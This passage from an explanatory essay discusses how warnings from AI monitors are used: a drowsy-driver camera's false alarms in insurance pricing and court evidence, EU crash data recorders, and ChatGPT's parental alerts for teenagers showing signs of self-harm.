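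An insurer would probably use warnings to set prices. Suppose two drivers are both drowsy as often as in the earlier example, but the monitor's false-alarm rate is still 5% for one and 10% for the other, whose eyes are naturally narrow. Over 10,000 minutes, the first driver gets 585 warnings and the second gets 1,080. An insurer that counted warnings would consider the second driver nearly twice as risky, although the two are equally safe. Even if warnings predict claims across all the insurer's customers, that doesn't make the price fair to the second driver.

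A court sees the warning only after something has gone wrong. Suppose drowsy drivers are ten times as likely to crash in the next minute as alert ones, whether or not they get a warning. Of the 585 warnings, 90 are correct and 495 are false. Among warnings followed by a crash, the ratio of correct to false is therefore 900 to 495, so about 65% are correct, and the court would be right to think the driver was probably drowsy.

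The warning alone does not show that the driver should have believed it. At the time, it was more likely to be false than true, and the driver may have already ignored dozens of false warnings. A fair hearing would also need the monitor's error rate and the driver's history of false alarms.

The record can also be evidence against the company. If a manager received forty warnings about the same night route and changed nothing, a court has good reason to consider whether the company is also at fault. Drivers therefore need access to the record, or the company could use the parts that blame them and leave out the rest. The GDPR gives people a general right to see the data an organisation holds about them.

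A company that promises to use a record only for safety may later want to use it for pay or discipline. The GDPR restricts such reuse, but deletion is a stronger protection, because nobody can reuse data that no longer exist. But deletion also destroys evidence that could have cleared the driver.

The European Union deals with this conflict partly by separating the camera from the crash recorder. New cars must have an event data recorder, which drivers can't switch off. It stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems around the time of a collision. The data must be anonymous, and national authorities may obtain them only for accident research and analysis. Investigators can therefore learn how a type of car behaves in crashes without keeping a video of every driver's face.

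### An assistant that alerts a parent

AI assistants can also infer a person's state from what they write and send a warning to someone else. In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that let a parent link their account to a teenager's. If the software detected signs that the teenager might harm themselves, a small team of trained reviewers looked at the case. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent had opted out.

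The main justification for alerting a parent is to protect the user, who is young and may be in danger. A teenager in crisis may not ask for help, and a message that stayed in the chat would reach only the person struggling to act on it. Human review should also catch some false alarms before they reach the parent. OpenAI acknowledged that some would still get through, but considered it better to alert a parent needlessly than to stay silent.

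Whether that is right depends partly on the parent. Most parents would want to know and would try to help. But some teenagers are in distress because of something at home, and alerting the wrong adult could make things worse. Others might stop confiding in the assistant if they knew a parent could be told, leaving both the software and the parent with less information. The AI Act's workplace ban doesn't address this, since the assistant is used at home and works from written words.

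An adult could have more control over a similar arrangement. While they are well, they could choose a friend for the assistant to contact, decide how much the message reveals, and say whether they may cancel it during a crisis. A short delay before sending would let them stop a false alarm. If they fear they would also cancel a real alarm, the assistant could send the friend a request to call that includes none of the conversation.
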